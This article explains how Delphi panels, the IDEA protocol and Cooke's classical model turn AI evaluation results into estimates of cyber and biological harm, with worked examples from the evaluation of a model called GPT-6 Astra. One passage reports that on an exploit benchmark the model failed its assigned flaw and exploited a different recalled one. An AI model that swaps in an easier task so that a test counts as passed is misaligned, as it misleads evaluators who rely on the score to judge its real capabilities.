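# Structured expert judgment for linking AI evaluation tasks to real-world harm

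## Why a test score does not by itself show danger

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, mainly in computer hacking and biology. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Those decisions depend on real-world harm, which the tests do not measure. Structured expert judgment is a family of documented procedures for linking test results to that harm. Analysts ask specialists for probability estimates, check how good the specialists are at giving them, and combine the answers. Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and public health agencies have used these procedures for decades, but applying them to AI test results is recent.

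The running example is a model that solves hard hacking puzzles. Someone must estimate how much more likely a criminal group has become to build working malware, the software that lets an intruder operate inside a victim's machines. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists this question in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, using puzzles from Cybench, a public collection.

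Using the puzzles to warn about crime requires three separate claims: that the model solves the puzzles, that solving them implies an ability that works against real company networks, and that criminals using that ability would do more harm than they otherwise would. Only the first claim comes from testing, while the other two come from experts, or from whoever makes the decision without consulting any.

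A hacking puzzle is a proxy task, a test that people use as a sign of a capability they can't test directly. Testers can't let a model attack a real bank, so they hide a short string of text behind a flaw in a program and count how often the model retrieves it. Suppose it retrieves 30 strings out of 40, a 75% success rate on puzzles. In practice nobody knows its success rate on real networks, but if it could get into only 2 out of 10, the drop from 75% to 20% would be the inference gap, the distance between what a test measures and what people take it to show about the world.

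A test score can overstate danger when the test is easier than a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has moved beyond single puzzles to "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through in a long chain of steps. But according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the ranges lack active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for triggering alerts. A score can also understate danger when a model refuses to answer test questions that it could have answered, or when an attacker would have more time and better tools than the testers allowed.

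Even if the ability carries over to the real world, criminals wrote malware long before language models existed, so what matters is how much the model adds. The baseline is the estimated probability or amount of harm when AI gives no meaningful help. Murray and colleagues gave their experts a baseline of 25%, meaning that a group without a model succeeds one time in four. Professional forecasters had estimated that figure in separate work. Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with an AI system than without it. If an expert puts success with the model at 30%, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a fifth more successes. With a 1% baseline, the same 5 points would mean six times as many successes, so an uplift figure means little without its baseline.

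Malware is also only one step in a crime. The group must first get into the network, and then find something worth stealing or holding to ransom. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) explains, in terms of risk analysis, that choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard, while running the test gives only part of what is needed to estimate how often the hazardous event will occur. Practical constraints on attackers may keep that frequency low, and the damage differs greatly from one capability to another. A model could therefore score very well and add little harm if writing malware was never what held criminals back, or score modestly and add a lot if malware was the one thing they were missing.

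### How a developer gets from results to a threshold

Most large developers publish a safety framework built on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. The simplest kind would be a rule such as "above 60% on this test, restrict access". In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that these frameworks set thresholds for what models can do without measuring the risk. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator sets a threshold for harm by requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

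OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a detailed recent case, as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on September 3, gives two conditions for that level, either of which suffices. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", where "hardened" means fitted with extra defences. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

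Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test in which a model is given known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and must write working exploits. OpenAI itself distrusted the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. So even the claim that a model solves the test task can need some interpretation. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. On this version, Astra clearly beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

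Tests led by OpenAI's own security experts came closest to the wording of the threshold. The experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised without offering hints. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this build lacked some of the production defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a shorter public account, OpenAI concluded directly from results like these that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

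The conclusion may well be right. The tests used real products with real defences, so the inference gap is far narrower than it is for puzzles. But getting from the findings to the conclusion takes several judgments that OpenAI does not spell out. The threshold refers to "many" systems, and the expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI does not explain whether a browser counts as a critical system, or how well defended a system must be to count as hardened. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, while its predecessor solved 34. Yet OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium,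 39% of Hard and none of the top "Elite" grade. The higher score on Hard than on Medium is a reason not to read these labels as a scale. Two careful readers could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether Astra meets the threshold.

The standard of proof is also left to judgment. OpenAI placed the GPT-5.6 models below Critical because in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. In August 2026, after preliminary results for Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and began to strengthen safeguards on that basis. By September it believed that the model met the threshold. Acting early on a possibility is sensible when the possible harm is large, but "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a reader cannot tell which.

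OpenAI does take harm into account. Its threat models include a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars, and its staff consider whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money that each would take. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but the public card gives no baseline or uplift for any of these threats, so readers cannot check that conclusion against a figure.

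In biology the judgment is easier to see, because OpenAI publishes what it calls indicative thresholds. For the "High" level, which concerns help to a novice working with a known pathogen, it compares the model with human specialists on four tests, one of them the Virology Capabilities Test. On another, about finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates, and Astra scored 48.4%. Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. One of those passes depends on how refusals are counted. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, where the threshold is 80%, Astra scored 63% before OpenAI counted its refusals as successes and 90% after. It is also unclear why outscoring four in five specialists should mark the point where a novice becomes dangerous. OpenAI concedes that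 trials in a real laboratory might change the conclusion.

OpenAI says that thresholds for the Critical level in biology are difficult to set. In one test, the model predicts how single changes to a human protein affect its function, and a score of 1 means perfect prediction. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. The panel was a respectable size, but the expert judgment was unstructured. The card does not report how much the experts' answers varied or whether any of them had a record of being right about such questions.

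The practice has not changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, lists evaluations "used to inform the assessment" of Critical cyber capability, and the company again found that the threshold was met. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading of the card, the independent writer Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the models also deserved the Critical label in biology, but was not confident that they didn't. An outside reader can hardly reach a firmer conclusion when there is no stated probability to disagree with.

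### Why nobody simply measures the harm

Measuring a model's effect would be better than asking experts to estimate it, if anyone could collect enough data. The most direct method is an uplift trial, which gives the model to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compares their results with those of the other half. Suppose the true effect is the rise from 25% to 30% in the malware example. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 1,250 teams with the model and 1,250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 25% to 65% would take only about two dozen teams on each side. Small trials can therefore detect a large uplift but are likely to miss a modest one, which could still do a lot of damage across thousands of attacks.

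The trial would still be a proxy, though a better one, because the participants would not be criminals and could not attack real companies. It would also take time, and OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 only eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6.

The other source is the record of actual incidents. Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper, find little data on harm directly attributable to AI systems. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the absence of attacks in recent years at least limits how high the risk could have been so far. Attackers seldom disclose their tools, and incident data arrive too late to inform the decision to release a model. Cyber offence has the richest record. The same paper describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers used AI but still asked experts to identify which steps of an attack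 take the most effort.

### Nuclear safety and the vocabulary of elicitation

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem half a century ago. By March 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Because there was no series of past accidents to count, Rasmussen's team worked out how chains of component failures could cause one, estimated the probability of each failure, and used expert judgment where failure records ran short. The team documented those judgments, so reviewers could see how widely the experts differed.

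The study, published in 1975, was poorly received at first. The agency that commissioned it also promoted nuclear power and wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, a conflict of interest similar to that of an AI company testing its own product. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, criticism was so severe that the Commission disavowed the executive summary, and only the major reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 restored the study's reputation.

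Formal procedures for expert judgment came partly from criticism of a later nuclear study, described in *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*. The study's first panel consisted mostly of in-house experts and project staff, and peer reviewers strongly criticised the work. For the second attempt, the organisers trained the experts in judging probabilities, helped them break hard questions into parts, interviewed them one at a time and wrote everything down. About 40 experts gave roughly 1,000 probability distributions, and reviewers received the result much better. The American nuclear regulator still issues guidance for this kind of work. Xing and Morrow (2024), in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, recommend it where data are sparse or do not apply to the question, which describes AI misuse fairly well.

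A probability distribution gives more information than a best guess. An expert who is asked how many of the next 100 malware projects by criminal groups with the model will succeed might reply, "probably about 30, almost certainly more than 15 and fewer than 55". Analysts record this reply as quantiles, which are values below which a stated share of the expert's probability lies. Here the 5% quantile is 15, the 50% quantile is 30 and the 95% quantile is 55. The range from 15 to 55 is a 90% interval because the expert sees a 90% chance that the true number falls inside it.

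Whether to believe the interval depends on the expert's calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals should contain the true value about 18 times. An expert whose intervals contain it only 10 times is overconfident and gives intervals that are too narrow for what they know. But an expert can easily fake calibration by giving very wide intervals. For example, "between 0 and 100" is always a correct answer to a question about how many of 100 projects will succeed, but it is useless. Experts therefore also need to be informative, which means concentrating probability in a narrow range. An interval of 25 to 35 is much more informative than one of 5 to 80. Roger Cooke's classical model scores experts on both calibration and informativeness.

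The scoring requires true answers, and the malware question doesn't have one yet. Analysts therefore also ask calibration questions from the same field, whose answers they already know or soon will. For example, they might ask how many of last year's 100 most serious software flaws attackers exploited within a month. If only half of the true answers fall within an expert's 90% intervals, the range of 15 to 55 for malware is probably too narrow as well.

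## How Delphi and IDEA panels produce estimates

An analyst who wants intervals like these from several experts has to decide how much contact the experts should have. Experts can't catch each other's mistakes if they work alone, but in a group discussion they tend to follow the most talkative member, and talkativeness is a poor indicator of knowledge. Delphi and the IDEA protocol both let experts learn from one another while keeping their estimates private.

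### A classic Delphi, round by round

In a Delphi panel, experts make estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and estimate again. The method originated at RAND, an American research institute, in the late 1940s. In 1953, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added the repeated rounds that now define it.

The organiser recruits experts, usually based on their experience, their publications or a colleague's recommendation. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, giving an estimate for every question and often a reason. The organiser then sends everyone a summary without names, which typically shows the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (which mark off the middle half of the answers). Organisers often ask only the experts whose answers fall in the top and bottom quarters to explain them, and circulate an edited version of their reasons (Dalkey, 1969, *The Delphi Method*). Everyone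 then estimates again, and may keep their old answer.

The panel repeats rounds until it has completed a fixed number or its answers reach a set level of agreement. The organiser should choose the stopping rule beforehand, because otherwise they could stop when the result suits them. The panel's estimate is usually the median answer from the last round. Members don't have to endorse it, so they may still disagree widely when the panel ends.

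### What IDEA changes

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with the steps investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and it does not seek consensus. Its developers began after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, and from 2011 they tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. Experts research the questions and give private estimates. They then see how their answers compare with the rest of the group's and discuss the differences with a facilitator, by email, by telephone or in a workshop. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically, usually by taking a plain average.

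IDEA's main change to Delphi is that the experts talk to each other. A Delphi panellist who sees an odd answer can at most read the reason for it, while an IDEA panellist can ask how the other person understood the question and what evidence they have that nobody else has seen. IDEA has only one discussion and one revision. Groups also have to be small. *Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model*, a paper on the spread of an oyster parasite, describes a workshop whose organisers split 18 experts into two groups because discussion works best with fewer than ten.

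IDEA panels usually estimate quantities through a four-part question. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, used it to ask Australian defence specialists about aircraft losses. Adapted to the next 100 malware projects by criminal groups that have the model, it would run:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of successes?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
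3. Realistically, what is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and your highest?

Experts give their limits first because people who start with a best guess tend to stick close to it. The word "plausible" discourages uninformative limits such as 0 and 100. Confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own interval, which people rarely believe. For questions about the probability of a single event, the guide drops the fourth part because experts struggle to say how sure they are of a probability.

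Experts will choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales their answers to a common one. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, do this in simple proportion. For a 90% interval the formulas are:

lower limit = best − (best − lowest) × 90 / confidence

upper limit = best + (highest − best) × 90 / confidence

Suppose an expert gives a lower limit of 24, an upper limit of 36 and a best guess of 30, and is 60% confident that the true value lies between the limits. To convert this to a 90% interval, each limit is moved one and a half times as far from her best guess, which gives 21 to 39. Earlier research found that experts are less overconfident when they choose the confidence level themselves, although asking for a 90% interval directly would be simpler.

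The proportional rule is crude, and it makes this expert look surer than she is if her uncertainty follows a bell curve. In that case, going from 60% to 90% should nearly double the interval, to about 18 to 42. Hemming and colleagues defend the rule as a way to make answers comparable during the discussion, and they tell experts to correct any rescaled interval that doesn't match their view. But they also score experts on the rescaled intervals, so the rule can affect the results.

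### An invented panel of three

Anna, Ben and Chloe answer the malware question. Each answer in the table gives the lowest value, the highest value, the best guess and the confidence, in that order.

| | First answer | As a 90% interval | Second answer | As a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 24, 36, 30, 60% | 21 to 39 | 22, 40, 28, 60% | 19 to 46 |
| Ben | 45, 75, 60, 75% | 42 to 78 | 25, 45, 35, 75% | 23 to 47 |
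| Chloe | 18, 36, 27, 90% | 18 to 36 | 18, 36, 27, 90% | 18 to 36 |
| Average | best guess 39 | 27 to 51 | best guess 30 | 20 to 43 |

In the discussion, the panel learns that Ben counted any malware that ran on the group's own test machine, while Anna and Chloe counted only malware that worked inside a victim's machines. The facilitator rewrites the question to specify a victim's machines, and Ben lowers his estimate a lot. Chloe mentions that many projects fail because the group breaks up, which no model prevents, and Anna lowers her best guess a little. Ben says he has seen a model get malware past security software, so Anna also raises her upper limit. Nothing in the discussion changes Chloe's estimates.

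The analyst averages the lower limits, the best guesses and the upper limits separately. The panel's best guess falls from 39 to 30. With a baseline of 25 successes in 100, its estimate of uplift falls from 14 percentage points to 5. Nearly all of that drop comes from clarifying what "succeed" means.

### Whether feedback and discussion help

Dalkey's 1968 experiments were an early test of feedback. His team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. The students then saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers and estimated again. The group median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and did not change on 80.

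The gain was small, and part of it arose because students who kept their first answers had tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. When the others moved towards the middle of the group, the group average shifted towards the better-informed students' answers.

Later studies mostly favour Delphi too. Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups beat a simple statistical combination of separate answers in twelve studies, tied in two and lost in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, tied in two and lost in one. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions differ in important ways from the original method. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their review, adds that there are too few validation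 studies to tell which parts of the procedure make it accurate.

IDEA's distinctive step is discussion, and Dalkey's results on discussion were discouraging. In one experiment, which used a procedure close to IDEA's, 23 students saw the group's answers and revised their own, then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and privately estimated again. The discussion improved the overall median on nine questions and worsened it on eight. In another experiment, circulating written reasons did not improve the estimates either. Perhaps students guessing at almanac figures had little evidence to share, and specialists from different fields have more. That is only a hypothesis, so the case for discussion depends on later tests.

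In one such test, Hemming and colleagues (2018) recruited 76 people to predict conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish, and randomly divided them into eight groups. Fifty-eight stayed for the second round. The researchers rescaled all intervals to 80% confidence. The typical group's intervals contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% after discussion, even though the intervals were no wider on average. Still, this gain means the intervals captured the true value on only one more of the 13 questions that the researchers could check.

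The results for best guesses were weaker. When participants revised a best guess, they typically improved it two times out of three, but when the groups' averages changed, they improved only 52% of the time. The study also had no control group that revised without feedback or discussion, so a second look at the questions might have produced the same improvement. Averaging gave a clearer benefit. In the second round, the averages of six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Averaging the guesses of all 58 people did no better than averaging those of a typical group of five to nine. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, which is a reason to recruit a varied panel instead of looking for the single best expert.

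In the defence study, Hemming and colleagues also found better calibration after discussion and revision. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA accurately predicted which published findings would replicate, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites early studies in which it did well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Much of this evidence comes from people who helped to develop the protocol. It supports asking several people, averaging their answers and letting them revise. There is less evidence that discussion itself improves accuracy, though it plainly helps when someone has misread the question.

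### How panels go wrong

Participants often misread questions even when organisers take care. The agencies that collect the reef data had checked the questions, but two were still ambiguous. On another question, one participant entered 60 starfish per two-minute survey tow, apparently after confusing starfish with coral cover, and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Questions about AI misuse are even easier to misread, because there is no established way of counting what "a group with the model" can do.

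Splitting a panel can make differences in interpretation worse. One group might assume unlimited attempts with the model and the other an ordinary subscription. The answers within each group would then look consistent, but the average across both groups would not be a valid estimate under either assumption. The organisers of the oyster workshop reduced this risk by having all 18 experts discuss the wording before splitting into groups.

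Anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in mind, is harder to prevent. The reef participants typically revised only three of their 13 best guesses. Background figures can also act as anchors, so the guide by Hemming and colleagues recommends withholding them until the discussion. That advice is hard to apply to estimates of uplift. The specialists who judged the Cybench puzzles needed the 25% baseline, but an expert who starts from that figure may adjust it too little and understate the uplift.

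Private estimates reduce deference but don't remove it. In a workshop, everyone can see who is speaking, so a junior researcher may quietly adopt a famous colleague's number. Reef participants avoided some of this by using code names and sending their comments through the facilitator. But people can defer to the group's answer even without any conversation. Dalkey found that how far students moved their answers depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the truth.

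Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy once people have seen each other's answers. In Dalkey's first rounds, groups whose answers were close together tended to make smaller errors. After feedback, the answers converged faster than the errors shrank, so the same degree of agreement went with a larger error than in the first round. In the invented panel, all three experts could have moved to 39 after the first round and agreed perfectly, but Ben's misreading would still have affected the answer. Anyone judging a panel's result needs to see the first-round estimates as well as the last.

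### The 2026 Delphi on AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi on 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all the rounds. The experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

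For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Between rounds, they saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments. The researchers set no consensus rule for these estimates and reported the averages after the third round.

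Under business as usual, the experts gave an average probability of 21.5% to catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% to such harm from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. They gave 18.0% to concentration of power, 16.6% to competition between developers or states, and 12.8% to false information. Of the 24 risks, 18 reached 10%. With pragmatic efforts, the estimates for the first two risks fell to 12% and the estimate for competition fell to 7%, but no estimate fell below 5%.

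Readers can't combine these figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and probably rise and fall together, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability. If 18 risks at 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%.

The study is more useful as a ranking, because the experts used one scale and one time horizon for every risk. The ranking is still rough. The 95% confidence intervals for the top two risks, 17% to 26% and 15% to 28%, overlap too much to tell which is higher. Different people also rated different risks, so a risk can rank high because its specialists worry more than other specialists do. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when all 272 experts picked their top three concerns from the full list.

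The percentages are less trustworthy than the ranking. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, though its summary page less carefully states that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The panelists were risk specialists without a forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts may also have pictured quite different efforts to reduce the risks, since the researchers deliberately kept the description of those efforts short.

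Better-calibrated experts would still not have shown what a test score implies about harm, because the questions did not include one. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covered everything from national programmes for autonomous weapons to a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf tool, and each expert had to imagine what models would be able to do by 2030. If a developer's new model solves 90% of a set of hacking puzzles and its last one solved 40%, the developer can't use the 21% figure to work out how much to raise its estimate of harm. It needs a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely one event is, assuming another has happened. For example, experts could estimate the chance that a criminal group builds working malware if its model can solve a particular puzzle. Murray and colleagues use IDEA to get such estimates, and the Cybench workshop was an early attempt.

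## How Cooke's classical model scores experts

In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on a test, whereas a plain average weights them all equally. Experts answer calibration questions as well as the questions of real interest, and the analyst uses their answers to the calibration questions to set the weights.

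Cooke and Goossens (2008) explain in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that the classical model is named for an analogy with classical hypothesis testing, which assesses how well observations fit a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the expert's stated probabilities are right, and the observations are the true answers to the calibration questions.

### Statistical accuracy

For each question, the expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall at or below the 5% quantile, 45% between there and the median, another 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and the last 5% above that. The expected shares are therefore:

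p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

After N questions, the analyst counts the true answers in each interval and divides by N to get the observed shares, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The gap between observed and expected shares is:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The gap is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart.

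Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some gap by luck. If the true answers fall into the intervals independently, with probabilities p, then 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for the size of chance deviations. (There are four shares, but any three of them fix the fourth.) Statistical accuracy is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the expert's:

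statistical accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Statisticians call this a p-value. A score near 0 means that an expert whose probabilities were right would rarely do this badly. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) stresses that the analyst uses the p-value only to measure how well the data support each expert, not to reject the hypothesis that an expert's probabilities are right.

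With ten questions, the score falls quickly as more true answers land outside the expert's 90% intervals:

| True answers in each of the four intervals | Number outside the 90% interval | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

Experts can also score badly by erring in one direction. Suppose that nine of ten true answers fall inside an expert's 90% intervals, which is the right number, but all ten fall below her medians. Her score is only 0.003, because she overestimates everything.

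The score does not depend on how far the true answer is from an expert's quantiles. A true answer just above the 95% quantile counts the same as one a thousand times larger, and a median that is nearly right scores no higher than one that is far off on the same side.

### Information

The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated an expert's probability is. The analyst first sets an "intrinsic range" to compare it with. This range is the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, extended at each end, usually by 10%. For a percentage, the analyst can use 0 to 100 instead.

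The analyst then assumes that each expert's probability is spread evenly within each of the four intervals, and compares the result with a background measure. This is usually a uniform distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally likely. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the range that the four intervals cover, the information score for one question is:

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

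An expert's overall information score is the average of their scores on the calibration questions. For example, an expert might give a median of 30 for how many of 100 malware projects will succeed, on a range of 0 to 100. With that median, a 90% interval of 5 to 80 scores 0.15, one of 15 to 55 scores 0.59, and one of 25 to 35 scores 1.77.

A high information score doesn't always mean a narrow interval. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares an expert whose quantiles are 40, 50 and 60 with one whose quantiles are 15, 17 and 75. Both score about 1.15, because the second expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel. One expert with extreme answers widens the range and makes everyone else look more informative, so analysts can't exactly compare information scores across panels.

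### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

The IDEA panel of Anna, Ben and Chloe averaged quantiles, which is different from averaging distributions. Suppose one expert's 90% interval is 10 to 20 and another's is 70 to 80. Averaging the quantiles with equal weights gives 40 to 50, a range both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both views and gives a wide interval, which better reflects what the panel knows.

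For example, two experts might each answer ten calibration questions. All ten true answers fall inside expert A's 90% intervals, five above A's medians and five below. For expert B, three true answers fall below the intervals, two between the lower bound and the median, two between the median and the upper bound, and three above the intervals, so B's intervals miss six of the ten.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
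|---|---|---|
| Observed shares s | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |
| I(s, p) | 0.105 | 0.751 |
| 2N × I(s, p) | 2.11 | 15.01 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.55 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Product | 0.55 | 0.0045 |
| Weight with no cutoff | 99.2% | 0.8% |

For A, the gap is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45). For B, it is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or 1.075 − 0.324.

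On a scale of 0 to 100, a centered 90% interval of about 38 to 62 corresponds to an information score of 1.0, and one of about 48 to 52 corresponds to a score of 2.5. B's narrower intervals make B 2.5 times as informative as A, but A's statistical accuracy is about 300 times higher. B would need an information score of about 305 to match A's overall score. Hanea and Nane found no information score above 3.81 among 322 experts in older studies. In practice, information only distinguishes between experts whose statistical accuracy is similar.

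A's score is below the maximum because ten hits out of ten suggest that A's intervals are slightly too wide. The evidence is weak, since a perfectly calibrated expert would get ten hits about 35% of the time.

### Choosing the cutoff

Any combination of the experts' answers has its own quantiles for the calibration questions, so an analyst can score it as if it were another expert. Cooke calls this imaginary expert the "decision maker", which is confusing because someone else makes the actual decision.

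To optimise the cutoff, the analyst starts with all the experts included and records the product of the combination's two scores. The analyst then drops the expert with the lowest statistical accuracy, recalculates the weights and scores the new combination. The analyst repeats this until only the expert with the highest statistical accuracy (or a tied group) is left, then keeps the combination with the highest product.

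An unrestricted search for the best weights would score at least as well on the calibration questions, but Cooke rejects it because the resulting weights often bear little relation to how well individual experts did. His restriction can lower the panel's score. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of Dutch office rents whose five experts included three portfolio managers, with statistical accuracies of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02. Combining the first and third managers would have scored higher than using the first alone, but no cutoff on statistical accuracy can exclude the second and keep the third. The first manager therefore received all the weight. A single expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels in their collection.

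These are "global" weights, which stay the same for every question. With "item" weights, the analyst multiplies an expert's statistical accuracy by their information score for each question, so an expert who gives a wide interval on an unfamiliar subject has less influence on that question. This is appealing if experts know the limits of their knowledge. When Hanea and Nane compared the two in 74 studies, item weights gave a more informative combination in 57% of them, but a higher combined score in only 41%.

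No theorem guarantees that either kind of weight will beat equal weighting, so whether they improve estimates is a question for the evidence.

### In what sense honesty pays

The combined score is an asymptotically strictly proper scoring rule, which means that in the long run, an expert gets the highest expected weight only by stating quantiles that match her true beliefs. If she makes her intervals narrower than her beliefs justify, her information score rises a little, but her statistical accuracy soon falls far more. Making them too wide lowers her information score and, over enough questions, her statistical accuracy as well.

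The cutoff is necessary for this result. The information score has no upper limit, so without a cutoff an expert could in principle compensate for any number of misses by narrowing the intervals further. The theory requires a cutoff above zero but doesn't fix its value, so analysts are free to optimise it.

The guarantee is limited. It holds over a long run of questions, and ten or 20 are too few. It also concerns an expert's average performance over a whole set, so it doesn't ensure that honesty is the best policy on each question. Most importantly, only the calibration questions affect statistical accuracy. An expert who wants to make a threat look larger could answer those honestly, earn a high weight, and then exaggerate on the questions of interest. Mixing the two kinds of question makes this harder, but experts can often recognise a calibration question about the past.

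### What the method needs

The method depends on calibration questions that resemble the real ones. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field whose answers will appear soon after the session. For example, an analyst could ask in November about vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. Unpublished past data from the same field and forthcoming results from a neighbouring field are acceptable. Past data from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

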